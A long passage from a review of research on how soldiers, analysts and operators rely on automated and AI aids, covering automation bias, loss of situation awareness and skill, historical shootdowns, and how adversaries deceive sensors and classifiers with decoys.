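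Bryant also observes that identification aids mainly help soldiers monitor their surroundings and, to a lesser extent, take action. They do not teach soldiers about the enemy, the terrain or the local culture beforehand, even though the project's own analysis found such knowledge to be a main contributor to correct identification. Soldiers therefore need another source for the knowledge that would let them doubt the aid.

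A little familiarity with AI can make people more likely to over-rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested the effect of experience with AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with a sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

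A short introductory course could therefore take some soldiers from ignoring an AI system to trusting it too much. The study doesn't show this directly, because it compared people with different amounts of experience instead of following them as they learned. Its respondents were also members of the public, who had no professional training in recognising aircraft and faced no consequences for shooting down the wrong one.

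### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts usually have more time than soldiers, but far more to read. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to brief a military leader on a chemical attack. Fourteen had an AI tool called deepCOM, which used a language model to answer questions in plain German, cite its sources and summarise articles. It also tagged names, places and dates. The other fifteen had the same interface with an ordinary keyword search.

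The material was 50 news articles connected with the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Only about a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were about something else. The articles also conflicted. Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that ordinary bombs had hit an insurgent gas store.

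Participants spent 25 minutes answering factual and analytical questions, citing a source for every answer, and five minutes judging how likely various claims were. Nitzl and colleagues scored them against the answers of seven experienced military analysts, who had no AI and no time limit and took almost four hours on average.

The soldiers with AI scored more than six and a half points higher overall on the written questions. The gains were clearest on questions with a short factual answer, such as who had held the town. The AI made no significant difference on questions that called for a longer argument from ambiguous material. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts' overall, although the improvement was significant in only two of the individual sets of questions.

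Some of this gain may have come from reading faster. Both groups answered fewer questions towards the end as time ran out, and a tool that finds facts quickly would let people answer more of them. That helps an analyst with a deadline, but it isn't the same as understanding the attack better. The scoring also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about a disputed event.

Two trick questions showed how the tool dealt with missing evidence. One was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the other was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answer to both was "none", but the AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer.

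The question about the explosion is more worrying for anyone studying an adversary, because it assumes something close to the Syrian government's account and the tool found support for it. An analyst who asked for signs of each explanation in turn might get apparent evidence for both, with no warning that one had no real support. Source citations help only if the analyst reads the cited passage and checks whether it answers the question.

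AI assistance did not make the soldiers more confident. On a three-point scale, confidence averaged about 2.0 in both groups and 2.4 among the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the time limit left everyone unsure whether they had missed something. It is mildly reassuring that a fluent summary apparently did not make people overconfident.

A tool can instead make analysts set out their reasoning. Sphinx, a workspace developed at an American air force base, has users break a broad question into parts, identify clues and record how each one supports their conclusion. It is a structured form of analysis, and Nelson (2024), in *Are Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) the Missing Component in Cognitive Warfare?*, does not describe it as AI. Forty active-duty personnel read an online mystery story, "The Haunted Portrait", which contained four clues. Half used Sphinx. In each half, ten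 people received the whole story at once and ten received it in five parts.

| Group (10 people each) | Clues found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Sphinx, story in parts | 30 (75%) |
| Sphinx, whole story | 27 (68%) |
| No tool, story in parts | 13 (33%) |
| No tool, whole story | 11 (28%) |

Despite this large difference in clues found, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they solved the mystery. In the best group, which used Sphinx and received the story in parts, six of ten people solved it. Nelson concludes that finding more clues led to better accuracy, but the results support only the claim that people found more clues. With ten people in each group, a moderate improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected.

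Even the improvement in clues calls for some caution. Sphinx users had to list the clues they found, while the others only had to give and justify a solution, so they could have noticed clues without writing them down. The statistical analysis also treated each person's four clues as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) studied the effects of advice that looks less tidy. Imagery analysts counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite images with what they believed was AI help. The advice was actually random numbers that averaged out to the correct count, so any single number could be far off. Some analysts saw only one recommended number. Others saw the results of six supposed algorithms, with statistics that indicated which was best.

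Of the 75 analysts recruited, 47 finished. Those who saw one number were off by about 6.1 on average, and those who saw all six estimates by about 3.9. The second group did not follow the recommendation more closely, so greater reliance does not explain its better results. In the training example, the six estimates ranged from 4 to 26 cars. A spread that wide would give most people a reason to count again, which the single figure "4" would not. This explanation goes beyond what Hood tested, because the fuller display also differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that a tidy answer discourages checking.

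Analysts who saw one number also felt they had relied on it slightly more, although their behaviour did not differ significantly. (The monograph's summary reports the opposite direction, but its detailed results are clear.) A second experiment, in which editors and business analysts counted mistakes in a text, also found fewer errors with the fuller format. The report of that experiment gives the same pair of averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for both errors and self-rated reliance, so one pair is probably wrong.

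Hood's other experiments recruited people online to judge whether imaginary films would be popular, and led some to feel like experts and others like novices. Those who felt like novices accepted more of the AI's recommendations when these switched between words and percentages after a practice round. Hood suggests that people who feel unsure of their ability rely more on advice when a task becomes less familiar. Judging films is very different from assessing intelligence reports, but a new analyst might well react the same way to a changed display.

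### Network defence

Network defenders now use language models to make sense of suspicious activity. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in security operations centres asked a language model over ten months. Most exchanges were short, and analysts commonly asked what a command or piece of system data meant, or asked for help wording a report. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of the questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to support their thinking and made the decisions themselves.

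This is good evidence that defenders don't simply hand their judgement to a chatbot. But explaining what a command does is a large part of comprehension. If the model wrongly describes an intruder's command as routine maintenance, an analyst who makes the final decision alone can still get it wrong because of the model. A record of questions also doesn't show how often the analysts checked the answers.

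*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, compared 148 analysts who investigated alerts with or without an AI agent. Those with the agent were 45 to 61 per cent faster and 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. Dropzone AI, which sells such an agent, was a partner in the study. The averages don't show what analysts do when the agent wrongly dismisses an alert caused by a real intruder.

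An intrusion is also easy to turn into a convincing story. Cheng and Houben warn that an AI system used in a criminal investigation might fill gaps in the chain of evidence with assumptions. Network defenders have the same problem. An assistant might report that an attacker logged in with a stolen password at 02:10, moved to a file server, copied a customer database at 02:40 and left at 03:05. The logs might show only an unusual login and a large transfer. If the file server keeps no record of who connected to it, nothing proves that the same person did both.

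If the story depends on four such links, each independently 90 per cent likely, the whole story has only about a 66 per cent chance of being true, though it reads as more certain than that. A defender who accepts it might reset one password and close the case while a second intruder is still in the network.

A defender checking the assistant's explanation needs to look for evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. If the assistant attributes a transfer at night to an administrator running a backup, the defender could confirm that the account belongs to an administrator and that backups usually run at night, but an intruder using the administrator's password would pass both tests. It would be more useful to check whether the login came from the administrator's own computer and whether the administrator remembers starting the backup.

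### Patriot and USS Vincennes

Official inquiries into two shootings show how these failures can look in combat. Both involved automated systems that were much simpler than current AI.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the system's criteria, which were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply.

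The crew had about a minute to decide. They were working alone because the equipment that would have connected them to other units was still on its way. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot, after a similar misidentification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that Patriot units had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the classifier misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more oversight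 and control of the system.

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US military found that crew members nevertheless reported it as descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

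The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. Their ship was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. One operator reported a military code, which investigators thought probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. The investigators concluded that at least one crew member then unconsciously made the data fit the expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

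| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the aircraft was | British military jet | Iranian airliner |
| What the system indicated | Anti-radiation missile | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| What the crew believed | A missile was attacking | A fighter was attacking |
| Time to decide | About 1 minute | Under 4 minutes |

More scepticism towards the machine might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had paid more attention to theirs. They believed they were reporting what the Aegis system showed, so their distrust was less a decision to reject its data than a failure to let correct data change a belief they already held. The same often happened to commanders in the MDC2 exercises.

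A general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would therefore have helped only one of the crews. In both cases, the aircraft's path over time could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's path was about to stop looking like a missile's, and the airliner was climbing when an attacker would probably have been descending. But the Vincennes crew's displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare successive altitude figures during a gunfight, while already expecting a fighter.

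## Projection, and taking over when the machine fails

To anticipate an opponent, an operator usually needs to know how the present situation came about. Suppose two contacts are both heading north at ten knots. One has held that course for an hour, while the other has been zigzagging, turning by 60 degrees every 12 minutes, and has only just turned north. A display of course and speed would look the same for both, and a forecast that extends the present course would put each four miles further north in 24 minutes. If the second contact keeps zigzagging, it will be two miles from its forecast position by then. A crew that has watched it for an hour would expect the next turn, but an officer who has seen only the latest forecast has no reason to expect one.

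Working out a projection also shows the operator what it depends on. Submarine crews need to know a contact's closest point of approach, which is how near it will come and when. Suppose a submarine is lying still and a contact five miles west and three miles north of it is moving east at ten knots. The contact will pass three miles to the north in half an hour. If it turns ten degrees towards the submarine, it will pass only about two miles away, and if it turns 31 degrees, it will pass overhead. Drawing the lines lets the operator see how much the distance depends on the contact's heading, which may not be apparent from reading "3 miles, 30 minutes" on a screen.

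Lack of history also makes it harder to notice that a forecast has gone wrong. Software that issues a new forecast every five minutes starts each one from the contact's latest estimated position, so the newest forecast never looks wrong at first. Suppose a contact moving at 12 knots turns 15 degrees every five minutes, while the software assumes a steady course. At each update, the contact is only about a quarter of a mile from where the previous forecast put it, but the forecast from 20 minutes ago is off by two and a half miles. An operator who remembers that older forecast, or who made their own, can tell that the contact keeps turning. An operator who reads each forecast as it arrives, as commanders did with RAID's predictions of enemy movement, may see only a series of small corrections.

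### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise automation may be slow to notice that it has failed and may struggle to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a car navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and had varying amounts of control over the decisions. The system then failed, and they had to decide without it.

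Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had worked with more automation could still report basic facts about the situation, which Endsley calls perception, but they understood less of what the facts meant, which she calls comprehension. Testing only whether they knew where things were would not have revealed this loss.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations. Operators may lose the skill through lack of practice, stop paying attention because the machine seems reliable, or get less feedback than they would from doing the work. They may also process information more passively when they watch a decision than when they make one. The experiment mainly supported this last explanation, which also applies most directly to forecasts, because an operator can watch a predicted track attentively for an hour without having to work out where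 the contact is going.

The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a similar pattern in path planning. People who were given an automatically proposed path did better on the task than people who chose the path for the software to use, but had significantly lower situation awareness.

### Submarine track management

A research group at the University of Western Australia has run the most relevant experiments, using a simulated submarine task. Participants watch contacts move on a tactical display, classify them from their behaviour, mark each one's closest point of approach and dive when necessary. All of these jobs require them to track where the contacts are and where they are heading, so the task involves projection. However, the contacts follow a script and do not respond to the submarine.

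In *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017) studied automation that gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to the participant. Their three experiments compared working without automation with three ways of using it: automation that was always on; adaptable automation, which participants switched on and off as they liked; and adaptive automation, which switched on and off according to task load. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed adaptive automation as a possible remedy for lost situation awareness and fading manual skills.

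| Automation, compared with none | Performance on automated tasks | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Better | Lower | Worse |
| Switched by the participant | Moderately better | Lower | Worse |
| Switched by the software | No benefit | No benefit | Worse |

Awareness fell in all three arrangements, even though participants still made every decision. Adaptive automation was the worst option because it reduced awareness without any benefit. The experiments did not establish why, but participants may have had to catch up on the contacts each time the software returned the work to them.

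When the automation stopped, participants did the work by hand without a significant drop in performance, but they did worse on a task that the automation had never covered and that required the same kind of information. If people no longer need to track a contact's heading for one job, they may not have it in mind for another. This side effect matters a great deal with an adversary, because an aid may take over the plotting that a commander would have used to judge the opponent's intentions, while still leaving the commander to make that judgement.

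In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2020) then compared students working with no automation, a low degree of automation or a high degree. The low degree gathered and analysed information, as in the earlier experiments, while the high degree recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared unexpectedly or started to give wrong advice.

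The low degree of automation improved performance moderately but reduced situation awareness and performance on the non-automated task. The high degree improved performance further and also lowered workload. It harmed performance on the non-automated task too, but no more than the low degree did, and the researchers found no additional loss of awareness. Participants managed to take over when they knew that either kind of automation had stopped, and when the high-degree automation gave wrong advice.

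On this evidence, a navy that had already decided to automate the analysis would lose little by adding recommendations. The comparison does not show that recommendations have no drawbacks, because some of the drawbacks had already appeared at the lower degree of automation. Finding no significant differences is also weaker evidence than showing that two conditions are equal.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) compared automation that recommends an action with automation that carries it out. One group had no automation, a second received recommendations, and a third had software that classified contacts and marked their closest points of approach by itself. Late in the task the automation failed, giving the second group wrong classification advice and entering wrong classifications for the third.

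Recommendations improved performance on the automated tasks and lowered workload, but participants did worse on the non-automated task. Software that acted by itself also lowered workload. It did the automated tasks without human involvement, so performance on them was perfect until the software failed. Compared with no automation, it did not measurably worsen performance on the non-automated task, situation awareness or return-to-manual performance. Participants may have had attention to spare for the remaining work because they did not have to check and approve each recommendation.

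However, participants whose software acted by itself were less likely than those who received recommendations to detect its failure. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked without automation. A person who has to approve a recommendation at least looks at the contact and the proposed label together, but nothing prompts that comparison when the software enters the label.

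This result separates an operator's ability to do the work by hand from the ability to recognise when to start, which people easily confuse. At ten knots, a submarine travels a third of a mile in two minutes and two and a half miles in 15. A skilled crew that needs 15 minutes to notice the software's mistake therefore starts from a much worse position than a less skilled crew that needs two.

### The lumberjack effect

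In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the general prediction about degree of automation (DOA) to a falling tree: the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works. When the automation fails, a higher degree should lead to a larger drop in performance, because the operator has lost situation awareness.

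Their evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that they published in 2014, with Onnasch as lead author. The experiments measured different things in different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of the results. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

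| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages are all in the predicted direction, and the benefit during routine operation has the strongest support. Because the method uses ranks, it cannot show how large the gains or losses were. A system that made people one second slower after a failure could affect the average as much as one that made them miss the failure entirely.

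The effect on awareness also varied between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. The average effect only just passed a one-tailed test, which counts evidence only in the expected direction. The researchers also counted some behaviour, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as a sign of lost awareness. That is a reasonable guess, but such cases cannot then be evidence that lost awareness causes people to follow wrong advice.

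In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had higher awareness and reported lower workload when the computer chose among the options. Under normal conditions, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but this slowed recovery after a failure. Awareness may have risen because automation freed attention that people then used to look around. The benefit would probably shrink if the operator had other work waiting.

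The meta-analysis also suggested that performance after a breakdown gets sharply worse when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. Across experiments that included both kinds of automation, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This finding has influenced advice to designers, who can read it as permission to automate analysis freely as long as a person still chooses what to do.

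The number deserves less weight than it seems to, because only two of the six experiments that spanned the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. One was Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Three of the six measured situation awareness, and only one of those found a loss. The 2020 submarine experiment also spanned the boundary and found no additional impairment beyond it.

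### Nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews followed test procedures either manually or with a computerised system that offered three degrees of support. In each scenario, a valve stuck open.

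Higher degrees of automation did not lower the crews' workload or harm their performance after the fault, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that people should be cautious about applying the prediction to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning's sceptical view came from earlier experience, and their 2018 paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* lists a series of control-room studies going back to 1997. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, and that complex systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather derive design principles from findings collected in realistic settings.

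Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. The most important is that the valve stuck but the procedure system kept working, while the prediction concerns cases in which the software is missing or wrong. In submarine terms, the crews had a contact that did something surprising and an aid that reported it correctly, a situation in which one would expect better software to help. The objection goes a little too far, since real automation often causes trouble when the world behaves in a way it was not built for, but an experiment in which the aid keeps working is still a mild test of the prediction.

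The measure of awareness was also unusual. At the end of a scenario, crews rated how important various plant measurements were. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, which is what a SAGAT question would test. Similarly, a submariner can know that range matters without knowing the range. By the end of a scenario, the crew may also have worked out facts that they did not know when the valve stuck.

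The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal operation with losses after a failure. The crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. The study also had only eight crews. If each crew is compared with itself, a study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. The crews had also met a stuck valve in an earlier scenario, so they had reason to expect another in later ones.

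These objections show that the experiment could have missed a real harm, but they do not show that trained crews suffer one. Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) test of 20 experienced air traffic controllers was also inconclusive. An aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft helped the controllers when it was accurate. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse than without it, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

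Accident records show that professionals fall out of the loop. Gawron's 2019 review lists 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and about 58 per cent involved lost awareness or out-of-the-loop crews. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation kept a tired crew safe, so it cannot show that a higher degree of automation makes lost awareness more likely.

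### Where the submarine results fall

The results of the submarine experiments match the meta-analysis on the benefits and on the danger of undetected failures, but are closer to Jamieson and Skraaning on taking over by hand.

| Outcome | Result in the submarine experiments | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Rose with a higher degree, though adaptive automation gave no benefit | Lumberjack effect |
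| Workload | Usually fell, most clearly with higher degrees | Lumberjack effect |
| Situation awareness | Fell with automated analysis, but showed no further fall with recommendations and no measurable loss with automated action | Divided |
| Return-to-manual performance | Little or no lasting loss at any degree | Jamieson and Skraaning |
| Noticing a failure | Worse when software acted than when it recommended | Lumberjack effect |
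| Accuracy just after a failure | Worse with automated action than with no automation | Lumberjack effect |

Automation that only analysed information already reduced situation awareness, which is unexpected given the boundary in the meta-analysis, but the loss did not keep growing as the software took on more. The results also do not support Jamieson and Skraaning's finding that awareness rises. Because the submarine participants were not experienced submariners, we cannot tell from the experiments whether expertise protects crews.

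The same university group has since found clearer harm to recovery in air traffic control. In Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, automation helped participants detect aircraft on course to come too close to each other. It sometimes failed to resolve these conflicts, and participants had to step in. People with the higher degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts more slowly than people with the lower degree. Response time alone does not show whether they noticed the conflicts later or took longer to solve them.

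Studies may disagree about how much harm automation does partly because they start measuring at different points. A participant who is told that the automation is off can turn their full attention to the contacts and rebuild the picture within a minute or two, but one who isn't told has to notice the failure first. Studies that measure only performance after takeover will therefore find less harm than studies that measure from the moment the automation fails.

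### Losing the skill itself

Taking over after a year of automation is different from taking over after an hour. The submarine participants had only just learned the task and had little time to forget it. A sonar operator who relies on software throughout a posting might forget how to find a contact unaided, and a recruit who trains with the software might never learn how.

The most direct recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths in live video of the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the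 AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points within months is large, and the task resembles searching a noisy sonar plot. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid AI, so the patients, the workload or something else may have changed at the same time. The figures also don't show whether the doctors lost ability or changed their habits. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may have searched less carefully without it, and a reminder might fix that faster than retraining.

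In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

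Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, found a similar drawback among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who handed over the work.

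Both experiments measured what people failed to learn, not whether they lost skills they already had, so they are a better guide to training new analysts than to whether experienced ones will lose their skills. Neither experiment involved an adversary or a changing situation. The quiz tested memory within minutes of the task, so it is weak evidence of what the developers could do after months of ordinary work.

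An organisation that wants to know whether its own people are losing skill could measure it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and calculating a drift rate:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

If an officer identifies 75 per cent of contacts unaided in January and 69 per cent in July, the drift is −1 percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida also compare the combined performance of person and machine with that of whichever does better alone. If the software alone scores 80 per cent in July and the officer using it scores 84, the combination does 5 per cent better than the software. Someone who evaluated the system only on this result would call it a success, even though the officer's own ability was falling.

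Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation, without human participants. They set the rate at which simulated people lost skill, so the simulation is not evidence that real people lose skill. Preventing skill loss did not make the combination better than its best member until they also added a term that let the person's remaining ability contribute to the joint result. This follows from how they built the model, but it is a useful reminder that an officer can stay skilled and still add nothing if the procedure never uses that skill.

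### When the opponent changes tactics

In most of these experiments, the automation fails at a definite moment and the situation continues as before. When an opponent changes tactics, the software may keep running normally, with only its forecasts getting worse. Results from participants who knew the automation was gone are therefore a poor guide. The 2021 submarine experiment is closer, because its automation kept running but gave wrong answers. Its finding on detection is the most likely to apply to a change in tactics, and it suggests that operators who only supervise will be slow to notice one.

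To notice a change in an opponent's tactics, an operator has to keep track of how earlier forecasts turned out. Suppose forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time while the opponent keeps to known tactics, and 40 per cent of the time after a change. A miss is then three times as likely after a change as before it. An operator who starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that tactics have changed will stay at 5 per cent if they treat each miss as an isolated error, but should raise it to about 14 per cent after one miss, 32 after two in a row and 59 after three.

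In the field, even a careful operator may be unable to check whether forecasts were right, because the opponent is hidden. Crews in the submarine simulation could see the contacts throughout. A real crew may get one faint bearing an hour after the forecast expired, and that bearing may fit both the old tactic and the new one. Experiments with visible contacts probably make failures look easier to detect than they would be at sea.

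Taking over by hand may also be harder in practice than in the laboratory. After the simulated failures, participants could return to the manual method they had learned, because the rules for classifying contacts had not changed. Against a new tactic, that method may be as outdated as the software. For example, an officer may have learned over many years that a certain kind of vessel always turns away when it hears an active sonar pulse. If the adversary's vessels no longer do this, the officer's unaided prediction will be wrong.

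An operator who has followed the contact's movements closely has the evidence needed to notice when the pattern changes, but must also be willing to give up an explanation that worked an hour ago. Long familiarity with a situation can lead people to hold on to an outdated pattern, as the human staff often did in the RAID games.

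## When the adversary deceives the machine

An opponent can mislead a commander by deceiving the commander's software. If an image classifier labels a mock missile launcher as real, a launcher appears on the map, and the commander may never look at the original photograph.

The opponent can hide from the sensors, so that the software estimates its location wrongly, or show them something false, such as a decoy. It can also imitate behavior that the software classifies as harmless. If a naval vessel keeps to a shipping lane at a cargo ship's speed, the sensor readings will be accurate, but a classifier that relies on course and speed will label it a merchant ship. More precise measurements of course and speed would not change the label.

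*Analytic Abduction* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people and AI should settle on an explanation of events, adds two forms of deception. An attacker may imitate another group's habits so that the defender blames the wrong one. It may also behave in a way that fits several explanations but none well, which can keep a careful defender from reaching a conclusion. Software that can leave a contact unlabelled makes fewer wrong identifications, but staying unidentified may be enough for an opponent who only needs time.

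Planted errors are worse than accidental ones because the adversary can prepare for their effects. Kott and Milks warn that an adversary who hides some facts and displays false ones can lead estimation software to conclusions that the adversary can partly predict. They add that acting on such an estimate can be "catastrophic".

### What one decoy does to an estimate

In the four-sector example, the estimated probability for sector C was 0.28 after the drone found nothing in A. Suppose another sensor now reports a unit in C. This sensor reports a unit 70 per cent of the time when one is there and 5 per cent when none is. The report is therefore 14 times as likely if the unit is in C as if it isn't, and the estimate for C rises to 0.84.

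That calculation assumes the opponent has left no decoy in C. Suppose that when the unit is elsewhere, the opponent places a decoy in C 30 per cent of the time, and that the sensor reports decoys as often as real units. If the unit is elsewhere, the chance of a report from C is now 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.245, instead of 0.05. A report is less than three times as likely when the unit is in C as when it is elsewhere, and the correct probability that the unit is in C is 0.52.

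| How often the opponent places a decoy in C when the unit is elsewhere | Correct probability that the unit is in C, after the report |
|---|---|
| Never | 84% |
| 10% of the time | 70% |
| 30% of the time | 52% |
| 60% of the time | 38% |
| Always | 28% |

Software that does not account for decoys shows 84 per cent in every row. In the last row, the report carries no information because the sensor is equally likely to report something in C whether or not the unit is there.

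A commander who requires a chance above 75 per cent before moving the reserve to C would move it if given the displayed figure but hold it back if given the correct one. Testing the sensor would not reveal the problem, because it does detect 70 per cent of units and raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The opponent chooses how often to use decoys and can change this after seeing how the commander reacts.

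### Why deception builds on what the target already believes

A decoy is more convincing where the target already expects the enemy. The same sensor report would have raised the probability of sector B, which the software already favoured, to 0.91, but that of sector D, the least likely, to only 0.69.

People's beliefs work in a similar way. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that an attack will come from the north will become 90 per cent sure after seeing evidence that is about four times as likely before a northern attack as before a southern one. To make the same person 90 per cent sure of the south, the evidence would have to be 21 times as likely before a southern attack as before a northern one. *Deception Maxims*, a 1980 study for the CIA, accordingly advised that it is generally easier to maintain an opponent's belief than to change it. In 1944, German commanders already thought that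 the Allies would probably land near Calais, and the Allied deception plan reinforced that belief.

This would be true even if the target weighed all evidence perfectly. People also tend to check a surprising report more closely than one they expected, so a decoy in an unexpected place is more likely to be exposed. *Analytic Abduction* describes a system that accepts an explanation only when the evidence for it passes a threshold and the explanation leads its rivals by a set margin. An opponent who knows which wrong explanation the defender is inclined to accept can supply evidence for it until it passes both tests.

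People and software differ in other ways that matter to a deceiver. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people tend to believe incoming information, whether or not they are busy, and that strong emotion makes them more vulnerable to falsehoods. Software has no emotions to exploit. But a decoy that fools one copy of a classifier will usually fool every other copy that has the same settings and is given the same picture. Two human analysts might disagree about the picture, which would alert them to a possible deception.

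An adversary who deceives a person through a machine can exploit the weaknesses of both. According to Allred and colleagues, people find repeated claims more believable and give more weight to sources they consider credible. False information can also keep influencing their judgement after it has been corrected. A single decoy may appear as a detection marker, then as a track and later as a sentence in a summary, and an operator could easily mistake these for three separate pieces of evidence. If the operator trusts the software, the decoy also seems more credible than a blurry shape in a field would.

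Much of the research behind these findings asked people only to judge whether statements or headlines were true, so applying the findings to a sonar or drone display takes some guesswork. Allred and colleagues themselves criticise this narrow focus.

### Decoys in recent wars

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, to deceive Russian drones. The drones passed the replicas' locations to warships in the Black Sea. According to a Ukrainian official, the replicas drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine had an interest in publicising this success, but an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Russian forces badly wanted to find these launchers, which probably made the replicas more convincing.

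This case shows that decoys can defeat drone surveillance, but it does not show that they defeated AI, because Russian personnel may have identified the launchers by eye. Evidence about computer vision comes from the Russian side, which covered some of its parked bombers with car tyres. A person looking at a satellite image can still see that these are aircraft. In September 2024, TWZ reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had cited the tyres as an example of something that makes aircraft hard for many computer vision models to recognise.

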